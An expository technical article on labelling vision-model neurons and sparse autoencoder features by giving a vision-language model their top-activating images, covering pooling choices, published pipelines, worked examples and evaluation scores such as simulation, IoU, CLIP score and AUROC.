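# Labelling vision neurons and sparse autoencoder features by showing a vision-language model their top-activating images

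## Units, dictionary features and the images that activate them

A vision model is a neural network that turns a picture into numbers, which later stages use to classify the picture, cut it into regions or match it with text. Training determines what the numbers in the middle of the network stand for, so researchers have to work out their meaning afterwards. A common method is to pick one of these numbers, run a large collection of pictures through the network, keep the handful for which that number is highest, and look for what they have in common. Researchers now often give the last step to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures together with text and writes text in reply.

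The subject model is the vision model under study, and the labeller is the vision-language model that writes the description. In the ordinary procedure, the labeller has no access to the subject model's internals. It receives a few pictures, sometimes with the active regions marked, and a request to describe what the pictures have in common.

### Units, and why one unit can respond to unrelated things

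Most current vision models are transformers. A transformer cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, called patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, give an exact definition of a neuron in such a model. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, a block that processes every patch separately. It takes the vector $h_t$ at patch $t$ and computes

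$$m_t = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h_t + b_{\text{in}})$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{in}}$ are learned numbers and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Each entry of $m_t$ is one neuron, so a neuron has one activation for every patch of the picture.

Convolutional networks, an older design, have channels instead. A channel is a filter that slides over the whole picture and produces a grid of values. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, follow earlier work in calling a channel a neuron too. The last stage of the network examined in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so one picture yields 49 vectors of 768 numbers each. Here, "unit" means a single neuron or channel of the subject model.

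Many units respond to more than one kind of thing, and researchers call these units polysemantic. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites a unit in the early network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cellphones and rulers.

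The usual explanation is superposition. The network represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to store them as overlapping patterns. Suppose two units represent three concepts, and a dog produces the activations (1, 0), a lamp (0, 1) and a boat (0.7, 0.7). As long as dogs, lamps and boats rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can tell them apart using both numbers together. Someone who looks only at the first unit will see that it is active for both dogs and boats, and will struggle to explain why.

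Evidence from Dravid and colleagues suggests that neurons with mixed responses persist in larger models. They counted the neurons whose activation patterns recur across independently trained vision models, which ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The count grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would bring only about four times as many recurring ones. The recurring neurons became more selective with scale, while the rest, a growing majority, stayed mixed. Their proposed explanation, that important concepts get their own neurons while minor ones share, relies on the assumptions of a theoretical model, but the counts do not depend on it.

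### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary features

If concepts are overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions and label those instead of the units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network for this purpose. Researchers train it on the activations of a subject model whose own training is over. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use a common variety, the TopK SAE, which comes down to two equations. Write $z$ for the subject model's activation vector at one patch. Then

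$$f(z) = \text{TopK}(zW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{SAE}(z) = f(z)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The product $zW_{\text{enc}}$, plus the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$, gives a raw score to every entry in a large dictionary. TopK keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the sparse code $f(z)$. The second equation rebuilds the original vector from that code. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the subject model's activation space. The SAE multiplies each row by its score, sums the results and adds the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets until the rebuilt vector is close to $z$.

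A dictionary feature is one of these rows, with its score (its activation) on each patch or image. Ferrando and colleagues trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million training photographs, and allowed 25 of them to be active at any one patch. For the middle layer of one vision encoder, they count 7,690 features as alive. The other 502 are dead, so in practice there is nothing to label. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a larger dictionary of 16,384 features. A 256 × 256 picture becomes 256 patches, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the SAE rewrites each vector with about 32 of the features.

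In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with text, and found a feature that is active on blue feathers. When they turned the feature down on a photograph of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

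There is decent evidence that SAE features respond to more similar images than raw units do. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduces a score for the similarity of the images that activate a unit or feature, giving more weight to images that activate it more strongly. In every CLIP layer tested, the best raw unit scored 0.01 and the best SAE feature scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary had no more features than the layer had units. In a survey with 1,000 questions, people judged which of two image sets was more focused, and their answers agreed with the score 79% of the time. The layer comparisons cover only the best units and features, so they provide little evidence about a typical feature.

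The SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few active features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary can meet structural conditions like these with no guarantee that its directions match concepts a person would recognise. So a feature needs a label just as a unit does, but there may be no good label for it.

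### From patch activations to a set of images

A feature has one activation per patch, so to rank whole images, researchers pool the patch activations into a single image activation score. Ferrando and colleagues write the score of feature $i$ on image $I$ as $S^{i,I} = g(f_i(I))$, where $f_i(I)$ is the feature's activations on all the image's patches and $g$ is the pooling function. The two usual choices for $g$ are the mean and the maximum, which can rank images differently.

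Suppose a feature activates on red stripes, and the subject model splits each image into four patches. Image A is a street with a barber's pole in one corner. Image B is a close-up of a faded striped awning.

| Image | Patch activations | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (street with pole) | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B (awning) | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking the images by mean activation puts the awning first, but ranking them by the maximum puts the street first. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) explains that the mean reflects how much of a feature an image contains, while the maximum reflects only the strongest spot.

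This can change what a unit appears to be about. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) shows images collected for the same channel under both rules. Summing the activations, which gives the same ranking as the mean when all images have the same number of patches, selected maritime scenes. Taking the maximum selected mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. A labeller shown only one of these sets has no information about the other.

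The mean is more common than the maximum. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as typical, Bai and colleagues use it for channels, and Zhang and colleagues average over 576 patches. Chiaburu and colleagues use the mean to choose images for explanation, and the maximum when another measurement needs one value per image. Averaging works poorly for features in early layers, some of which are active on a single patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that the top whole image is uninformative for such features, and shows the top patches instead. Some SAEs need no pooling because they work on the class token, a single vector that many transformers use to summarise the whole image. This gives one activation per image but doesn't record where in the image the feature was active.

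The top-k set of a feature is the $k$ images in a chosen dataset with the highest image activation scores. These are the feature's top-activating images. This $k$ is unrelated to the $k$ in TopK, which limits how many features can be active at a patch. Ferrando and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use $k = 5$, and Zhang and colleagues select from 46,684 images.

A feature's top-activating images depend on the dataset they are drawn from. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that is active on Brazilian scenes, including the flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, and searched for a counterpart in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. One DINOv2 feature was active on their Brazilian test images, but its top-activating images in ImageNet were lamps, so they concluded that it does not reliably detect Brazil. They would have mislabelled the feature if they had looked only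 at the images they chose by hand. A top-k set is also incomplete, because it contains only the extreme cases from one collection and leaves out everything that activates the feature moderately.

### How a vision-language model reads a picture

The labeller first resizes each top-activating image to a size its vision encoder accepts. The encoder, usually a transformer like the ones above, cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, a learned layer then projects these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, producing image tokens. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) notes that LLaVA joins image and text tokens into one sequence, which the language model continues word by word. Other designs keep the image out of the sequence and feed it to the language model through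 extra attention layers, as *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes.

The number of vectors per picture varies widely between models. Ferrando and colleagues give 4,096 for the encoder of Gemma 3, which works at 896 × 896 pixels, and 256 for InternVL3-14B, which works at 448 × 448. Zhang and colleagues give only 32 for an older model, Instruct-BLIP. The language model does not receive any detail lost in resizing and encoding.

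### A short history of automatic labels

At first people inspected the images themselves, which gave good descriptions but took a lot of work. Bai and colleagues describe the methods that followed. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compared the region where a unit was active with regions that annotators had labelled, pixel by pixel, with concepts from a fixed list. If the overlap was large enough, it assigned that concept to the unit. CLIP-Dissect (2023) needed no pixel annotations because it used CLIP to match images with concepts, but someone still had to supply the list of concepts.

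MILAN (2022) generates free-form descriptions with a captioning model trained on what people had written about 20,000 units. Bai and colleagues found that it generalised poorly beyond that training data. Their own method uses existing models without further training. BLIP captions each top-activating image separately, and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises what the captions share. GPT-3.5 Turbo receives only the captions, so the summary cannot include a texture that no caption mentions.

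In 2023 OpenAI tried the idea on text, using GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a small language model, and to score them by how well they accounted for the neurons' activations. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI said the vast majority scored poorly, and that even the high-scoring ones describe only a correlation, which may fail on unfamiliar text.

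Vision-language models made the intermediate captions unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues showed LLaVA-OV-72B the five top-activating images for each feature, with the inactive patches blacked out, and asked it what the images had in common. They had extracted the features from a smaller model in the same family, using an SAE with 131,072 entries, far too many for people to go through by hand.

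## How a vision-language model turns top-activating images into a label

The labeller does only one step in an eight-step procedure. For the features of an SAE, the steps are as follows.

1. Run every image in a chosen dataset through the subject model and the SAE, and record each feature's activation on each patch.
2. Pool the patch activations into one score per feature and image, and rank the images for each feature.
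3. Keep the $k$ images with the highest scores.
4. If wanted, mark the patches where the feature is active.
5. Assemble the images, either as separate pictures or tiled into one exemplar grid.
6. Send them to the labeller with a written instruction.
7. Pick the label out of the reply, or record that there was none.
8. Store the label together with the images, scores and marked regions, so that someone else can check it.

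To label raw units, researchers skip the SAE and record the units' activations directly. Steps 1 and 2 cover the whole dictionary in one pass over the dataset, and the other six run once per feature.

The first step can produce an unmanageable amount of data, about 3.5 trillion activations for Zhang and colleagues' images and dictionary. Their SAE keeps at most 256 features active at a patch, so they stored only those, about 6.9 billion values. Even so, they report that computing and storage limits kept their image collection small, and that they may have wrongly classified some features as inactive. For example, a feature for sundials will seem inactive if the collection has no sundials. Ferrando and colleagues varied the size of the collection and found that labels improved as it grew, with diminishing returns beyond about 15,000 images.

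### The labelling step as a formula

Ferrando and colleagues write the labeller's part of the work in one line:

$$\mathbf{e}_i \sim m_{\text{exp}}(\mathbf{e} \mid P, \mathcal{T}_i^k)$$

Here $i$ is the feature's number, $\mathcal{T}_i^k$ is the set of its $k$ top-activating images, and $P$ is the written instruction, or prompt. The formula treats the labeller, $m_{\text{exp}}$ (short for "explainer model"), as a probability distribution over word sequences $\mathbf{e}$, given the prompt and the images. The sign $\sim$ means that the label $\mathbf{e}_i$ is drawn from this distribution.

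A language model draws its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the answer consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its probability is

$$m_{\text{exp}}(\mathbf{e} \mid P, \mathcal{T}_i^k) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, P, \mathcal{T}_i^k)$$

A second run on the same images can return a different label unless the researcher sets the vision-language model to always choose the most likely token.

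The index $i$ appears on the right-hand side of the first formula only in $\mathcal{T}_i^k$, so two features with the same top-activating images give the labeller the same input. Suppose one feature is active on birds and another on the branches they perch on, and both have the same five top-activating photographs. If the images are unmarked, the labeller draws both labels from the same distribution, and at least one is likely to be wrong.

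Marking the active regions of an image means the labeller sees a different image from the one the vision model saw. Ferrando and colleagues tried a mask that hides every patch where the feature is inactive, and a heatmap that tints the image green, more strongly where the activation is higher. The mask removes the surroundings, which the labeller may need to recognise a fragment. The heatmap keeps them visible but changes the colours, which is a drawback if the feature responds to a colour. Neither method is possible when the feature has a single activation for the whole image.

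A program then has to find the label in the reply. Zhang and colleagues told the labeller to put a fixed tag before its description, and to write that it could not produce one if it found no meaningful pattern. A smaller language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, shortened the descriptions. For example, a sentence about a feature activating on train tracks became "Train tracks".

Giving the model an explicit way to decline to label seems worthwhile. In a control test, Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a blank white picture and asked it to describe the highlighted element. It described a stylised bird in flight, although two smaller models in the same family correctly reported a blank picture. The researchers suggest that the unnatural input may have caused the error.

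### A worked example: leaf veins

Suppose that feature 4,210 in some dictionary is active on the veins of leaves, and that nobody knows this yet. The subject model cuts each photograph into 16 patches. On a photograph of a fig leaf held up to the light, the feature has an activation of 6 on twelve patches and 0 on the other four, so the mean is 72/16 = 4.5. No other image in the dataset scores higher. With $k = 9$, the ranking gives this set:

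| Rank | Image | Score | Where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fig leaf held up to the light | 4.5 | The leaf |
| 2 | Underside of a green cabbage leaf | 4.2 | The whole picture |
| 3 | Red maple leaf in autumn | 3.9 | The leaf |
| 4 | Dried leaf skeleton on white paper | 3.8 | The leaf |
| 5 | Caterpillar on a green oak leaf | 3.1 | The leaf, but not the caterpillar |
| 6 | Spinach in a market crate | 2.9 | The nearest leaves |
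| 7 | Fossil leaf in grey stone | 2.6 | The print of the leaf |
| 8 | Hand holding a green birch leaf | 2.3 | The leaf, but not the hand |
| 9 | Raindrops on a green grape leaf | 2.1 | The areas between the drops |

The researcher adds heatmaps to the nine images and sends them to the labeller with an instruction to answer in one sentence that begins with a fixed phrase. The labeller returns, "The highlighted element in the image is a network of branching veins on a leaf." The program removes the fixed phrase and stores "network of branching veins on a leaf" with the nine images and their scores.

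That is a good label. Two worse ones would have been easy to get. "Plants" is too broad, although it fits all nine images. "Veins of a fresh green leaf" is too narrow, because it fits six of them and leaves out the maple leaf, the skeleton and the fossil. A careful reader of the nine images could reject the narrow label straight away. Rejecting the broad one takes other images:

| Further image | Activation | "Plants" | "Branching veins on a leaf" | "Veins of a fresh green leaf" |
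|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown beech leaf on a path | 1.8 | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Lettuce leaf on a board | 1.6 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Cactus in a pot | 0 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Mown lawn | 0 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The feature is inactive on the cactus and the lawn, which rules out "plants", and active on the beech leaf, which rules out the narrow label. Only the middle label fits all four activations.

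Even the good label goes slightly beyond the evidence. The feature might also be active on the veins of a dragonfly's wing or on aerial photographs of a river delta, in which case "branching networks" would be the better label. None of these thirteen images would reveal that. Some researchers give the labeller contrast images to help it find where a feature stops responding, but here those would help only if they included a dragonfly's wing or another branching network.

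### Two early systems

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (March 2024) proposed in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* that large foundation models could explain vision neurons without human intervention. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) described a full pipeline that used GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, as the labeller. They took the 50 images that activated a unit most, discarded 14, then shrank the other 36 and tiled them into a single picture. One picture cost less to send than 36, and the method would also work with models that accept only one image.

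They chose the 36 by similarity. CLIP turns each image $u$ into a vector $h(u)$, and the distance between two images is $d(u,v) = \lVert h(u) - h(v) \rVert_2$. From the set $V$ of 50 images they kept the subset

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subset V,\ |S| = 36}\ \max_{u,v \in S} d(u,v)$$

This is the group of 36 whose two least similar members are as close together as possible. There are about 940 billion ways to choose 36 images from 50, so they did not compare every group. They set a distance, connected every pair of images closer than that, and looked for 36 images that were all connected to one another. They then used binary search to find the smallest distance at which such a group existed.

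They added this filter because, in trials, GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when the images had no single identifiable concept in common. But the filter can hide a mixed response. If a unit's top 50 images are 40 cat faces and 10 car fronts, the 36 that pass the filter may well all be cats, and GPT-4V will then see no cars.

Hoang and colleagues first tested the method on the last layer of ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier, where the correct labels are known because each neuron corresponds to one ImageNet class. GPT-4V gave interpretable labels for 99 of the first 100 neurons, compared with 11 for FALCON, an earlier method that takes its words from a large collection of captioned images. However, a label could count as interpretable without identifying the class. The neurons for great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead were all labelled "sharks", which is too broad. The neuron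 for tench, a freshwater fish, was labelled "people holding fish", presumably because many photographs of tench show anglers holding them. The first 100 classes are all animals, so this test provides no evidence about neurons for tools or buildings.

They then labelled 512 neurons in the last layer of a CLIP model, choosing images from a collection of one million. MILAN, the captioning method from 2022, had labelled 168 of these neurons "text". GPT-4V often named the word that activated the neuron, or the kind of place the text came from, such as video games. Its labels also used a larger vocabulary than MILAN's. Because varied labels can still be inaccurate, they built a separate check.

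To check the label, the language model LLaMA 2 13B first names a broader category for it and then five sibling concepts in that category. It then writes pairs of captions, one containing the labelled concept and the other a sibling. An image generator turns the captions into 50 examples and 50 counterexamples. The score is the share of the 2,500 possible example-counterexample pairs in which the example activates the neuron more.

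The siblings make this a harder test than random pictures would. Suppose a neuron responds to golden retrievers and someone labels it "pembroke", another breed of dog. That label and the correct one might both score well against pictures of cats and horses, but the wrong label should do worse when the counterexamples include other breeds. One neuron, labelled "nfl team merchandise", scored 0.984. Refusals scored zero. The check depends on LLaMA 2 choosing sensible siblings, and it sometimes chose badly. For instance, it offered "rectangles" as an alternative to "lines", even though rectangles are made of lines.

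Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with a model that anyone can download, and labelled SAE features instead of units. They studied LLaVA-NeXT-8B, attaching the SAE to the 25th layer of its language model, which processes image tokens and words with the same weights. They reported results for 5,000 features, just under 4% of the dictionary.

To test the labels, they had a segmentation model outline whatever the label named in each image. They then measured how well this outline overlapped the feature's active region, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. This overlap score averaged 0.20, against 0.005 for randomly chosen images. It was highest for features that a language model had classed as materials (0.39) and lowest for colours (0.10). They point out that a label can be accurate even when the overlap is low. The test used the same five images the labeller had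 used to write the label, so it could not detect a label that was too narrow.

They also asked judges whether the labels matched the marked regions. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, accepted 89% of 600 cases. People made two judgements on each of 60 cases and accepted the label in 75% of those 120 judgements. The samples differ in size, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a model's approval alone.

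Zhang and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT-8B with 100 features that had object labels, fixing each in turn at a high activation and asking the model what it saw in a plain white picture. Only 11 of the features changed the answer. When they steered a feature that was active on chairs while the model wrote a story, the story was about a chairman. The label "chair" described the images correctly but was little help in predicting how the feature would affect the model's text.

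### Published recipes from 2024 to 2026

Later studies kept the same basic procedure but changed what the labeller receives. In *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders*, Tang, Lagzian and colleagues (2025) gave the labeller both pictures and their captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) used labelled features to examine how a classifier responds to pictures unlike its training data. To label the features, they listed each image's activation strength under the grid and gave the labeller a few completed examples to imitate.

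| Study | Labeller | Images per feature | Layout | Region marking | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4V | 36, chosen from the top 50 or 100 | One grid | None | Short phrase |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | LLaVA-OV-72B | 5 | Separate images | Inactive patches blacked out | Short description after a fixed tag, or a statement that none is possible |
| Tang and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A set of strongly activating images | Images with their captions | None | One common pattern in square brackets |
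| Ferrando and colleagues (2026) | Gemma 3 27B or InternVL3-14B | 5 | Separate images | Mask or heatmap | One sentence with a fixed opening |
| Karmacharya and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.5 | 9 | One 3 × 3 grid | None | Phrase that completes a sentence |

The figure of nine images in the last row comes from the prompt that Karmacharya and colleagues printed. Elsewhere in the paper they give 25, so anyone repeating their work would have to find out which number they used.

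The table doesn't show which recipe is best, because the studies also differ in subject model and image collection, but it helps explain some likely differences in the labels. Tang and colleagues' labeller could write a plausible label from the captions alone. That suits their SAEs, which they trained on joined image and caption vectors, but a label may describe something that appears only in the caption. They kept a label only if it reached at least roughly 80% accuracy in their own check, and 5,309 remained from millions of candidate features.

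Ferrando and colleagues use an unusual setup in which Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B each describe features of their own vision encoder, which also processes the top-activating images. The labeller therefore shares any weaknesses of the encoder it describes, whereas a labeller with a different encoder, such as GPT-4V describing ResNet50, may have different ones.

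## How the accuracy of a label is measured

A label can be treated as a prediction about which images activate the feature. For example, the label "Network of branching veins on a leaf" implies that the feature will be active on a close-up of a leaf and inactive on a cactus, which anyone with the subject model can check. With thousands of features, the difficulty is deciding which test images each label applies to.

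*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 published evaluation methods into one scheme. Each method compares two lists of numbers, with one entry per image or patch. One list holds the activations. The other records how well the label applies, according to human raters, an annotated dataset or another model. The methods differ in where the second list comes from, which images they use, and the formula that compares the lists. Oikarinen and colleagues also insist on held-out images, because a label can by chance fit the images it was written from.

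### Simulation

In simulation, a model called the simulator receives the label and some test images, but not the activations, and predicts the activation at every patch. The score is the Pearson correlation between prediction and reality:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)(s_j - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)^2}}$$

$a_j$ is the real activation at patch $j$, $s_j$ is the predicted one, and the bars denote means. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Scale makes no difference, so predictions that are all double the real activations still score 1. OpenAI scored its GPT-2 labels this way in 2023.

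Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, adapted the method to pictures. They studied LLaVA 1.5, whose language model has 352,256 neurons in the layers they examined. They ran the model on about 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions and ranked the samples by activation for each neuron. GPT-4o received the samples ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, with each image patch obscured more heavily the less active the neuron was there, and wrote a one-sentence label. For one set of five photographs of rooms, GPT-4o wrote "things related to indoor settings or rooms" when shown the originals and "things related to lamps" when shown the obscured versions.

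The labels were tested on the samples ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. GPT-4o could not reliably locate individual patches in pictures, so it was replaced as the simulator by Grounded SAM 2, a segmentation system that outlines whatever a text names. The predicted activation is 1 for patches inside the outline and 0 for all others. These predictions can't represent a unit being twice as active on one lamp as on another, so even a perfect label would usually score below 1.

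| Units | Simulator | Labels from top samples | Labels from random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, responding to images | Grounded SAM 2 | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| LLaVA 1.5, responding to text | GPT-4o | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| InternVL 2.5, responding to images | Grounded SAM 2 | 0.148 | 0.132 |

Each row covers 800 units. For units that respond to images, labels written from five random samples scored almost as well as labels written from the top-activating samples. Either the real labels are poor, or this score barely separates good labels from bad ones. GPT-4o presumably still received the activations for the random samples, so the labels written from them were probably better than guesses. The examples that Xu and colleagues illustrate for units that respond to images score between 0.31 and 0.66, far above the average.

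Chiaburu and colleagues give the language model Gemma captions instead of images, both to write a label and to test it. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5 caption each of the 16 squares. Gemma writes a label from the captions for five of a feature's ten top-activating images and the activation of each square on a scale from 0 to 10. The same Gemma model then receives the label and the captions for the other five top-activating images and five random ones, and predicts the activation of all 160 squares.

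The study covered 27 combinations of subject model, dataset and SAE type, with 200 features in each. The mean correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. All nine combinations with a TopK SAE scored 0.16 or less. This is weak evidence against TopK SAEs in general, because these kept about 2,460 of their 12,288 features active at every patch, whereas Ferrando and colleagues allowed 25.

When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares, the mean score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on the captions matching their squares. When they labelled the raw units of DINOv2 on a dataset of bird photographs, the mean was 0.28, compared with 0.35 for the SAE features. The gap almost disappeared in an early layer, but 181 raw units in that layer were excluded because their real and predicted activations were all zero. They did not test random directions in the activation space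 as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.35 an arbitrary direction would reach.

Larger Gemma models did not always score higher. Gemma 4 scored 0.20 with 2 billion parameters, 0.33 with 4 billion, 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion. The captions may have limited the scores of the larger models.

A label can score well even if it leaves out something the feature responds to. In one printed example, Gemma labelled feature 4,762 as responding mainly to "green vegetation", and the label scored 0.76, one of the better scores. But one of the squares Gemma had used to write the label was captioned as blue and white sky and had an activation of 6, higher than the 5 for a grassy field.

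They also asked people to do both of Gemma's tasks for two features, using the pictures instead of captions. Sixteen participants gave usable answers. Gemma scored 0.66 on a feature for branches and 0.88 on one for water, while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Gemma's and the participants' scores for each image had a correlation of 0.62, but with only 14 images, the 95% confidence interval was 0.13 to 0.87. Both features were easy to name, so the survey provides little evidence about obscure ones.

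### Overlap with a segmented region

The overlap score that Zhang and colleagues used compares two regions and leaves activation strength out. Let $M_{\text{feature}}$ be the set of patches where the feature is active and $M_{\text{seg}}$ the set of patches that the segmentation model outlines when given the label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{seg}} \cap M_{\text{feature}}|}{|M_{\text{seg}} \cup M_{\text{feature}}|}$$

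For example, a new photograph of a caterpillar on an oak leaf is divided into 16 patches. The leaf-vein feature is active on 10 of them. Given the label, the segmentation model outlines 12 patches, including 9 of the active ones and 3 where the caterpillar covers the leaf. The two regions share 9 patches and together cover 10 + 12 − 9 = 13, so the IoU is 9/13, or 0.69.

Ferrando and colleagues average the IoU over the five top-activating images in a held-out set of 50,000, so the score includes no image on which the feature is inactive. If a cabbage leaf fills the whole picture, the segmentation model may well outline all of it for "leaf veins", "plants" and "something green", which would give all three labels an IoU of 1. IoU also cannot be computed for features with a single activation per image.

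IoU can favour a different label from other scores. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) compared IoU with AUROC on a unit in ResNet18, a convolutional network trained here to recognise scenes. The concept with the highest IoU was "car" and the one with the highest AUROC was "ocean", although the two scores usually rise together.

### Similarity between the label and the images

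Because CLIP produces vectors for text as well as images, it can compare a label with the images directly. Ferrando and colleagues hide the inactive patches of each top-activating held-out image and compute

$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{I} \cos\big(u(\mathbf{e}),\, v(I)\big)$$

where $u(\mathbf{e})$ is CLIP's vector for the label, $v(I)$ is its vector for the masked image, and the sum runs over the $k$ images. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

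This takes little compute, since it needs neither a segmentation model nor generated images. But it measures how well the label matches the images, and a label can match them without describing what activates the feature. If every top-activating image shows a bird on a branch and the masks leave part of the bird visible, "bird" may score well for a feature that detects branches. CLIP's weaknesses also affect the score.

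*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a similar model, SigLIP, in a way that is closer to simulation. Instead of a simulator's written predictions, it uses SigLIP's similarity score for each real image to estimate how strongly the labelled concept is present. The label scores high if the unit's activation rises with that estimate.

### Images generated from the label

Hoang and colleagues' check, with its generated examples and counterexamples, belongs to this family. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use a control set of real photographs instead of counterexamples. The mean activation on the generated images is the simplest score. AUROC uses the control images as well:

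$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

Here $A_1$ holds the activations on the generated images and $A_0$ holds those on the controls. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 when the generated image has the higher activation and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the pairs where the generated image's activation is higher.

Suppose the leaf-vein feature has activations of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 on four control photographs. The generator makes four pictures for "branching veins on a leaf", and the feature's activations on them are 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2. The first two exceed all four control activations, the third exceeds three, and the last exceeds two. The generated picture therefore has the higher activation in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. The table also includes the two worse labels from the earlier example.

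| Label | Activations on generated images | Mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plants" | 2.0, 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| "Branching veins on a leaf" | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 1.55 | 0.81 |
| "Veins of a fresh green leaf" | 3.5, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 2.75 | 1.00 |

The broad label scores poorly, as it should, because the generator draws cactuses and lawns as well as leaves. But the overly narrow label beats the correct one on both scores, because every picture drawn from it activates the feature strongly and the test contains no autumn leaves or fossils to show what the label leaves out.

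Ties also affect the score. SAE features have zero activation on many images, and the formula counts a tie as zero. If a tie counted as half a win, which is a common convention, "plants" would score 0.56 instead of 0.44, so it is worth checking which convention a study uses.

Kopf and colleagues also report the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Unlike AUROC, this reflects how much stronger the response is. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead rescales the mean activation $a(k)$ for label $k$ against all the labels in a candidate set:

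$$\phi(k) = \frac{a(k) - \min_t a(t)}{\max_t a(t) - \min_t a(t)}$$

The correct label in the table scores (1.55 − 0.75)/(2.75 − 0.75) = 0.40. A score of 1 means only that no other candidate produced a higher mean activation.

Generated images are usable only if the subject model responds to them much as it does to photographs. Kopf and colleagues checked this with four ImageNet classifiers and 50 classes for each. The output unit for a class was only slightly more active on generated images than on real ones. For ResNet18, the true class names had an average AUROC of 0.98, and random ones had 0.47. These results are strong, but they concern objects such as coffee mugs, which image generators draw well. Kopf and colleagues also found that labels for lower layers scored worse than labels for higher ones. The lower-layer labels may be less accurate, or faint textures may be harder to generate.

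Ferrando and colleagues provide a rare comparison of several scores with the scores that unrelated labels get. To produce labels unrelated to the 1,000 features under test, they added random directions to the vision encoder's activations while it processed a blank picture, and had Gemma 3 27B describe the result. They repeated the procedure with each feature's own direction, and also labelled the features in the ordinary way from masked top-activating images.

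| Score | Top-activating images | Steering with the feature | Steering with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.149 |
| CLIP score | 0.190 | 0.186 | 0.179 |
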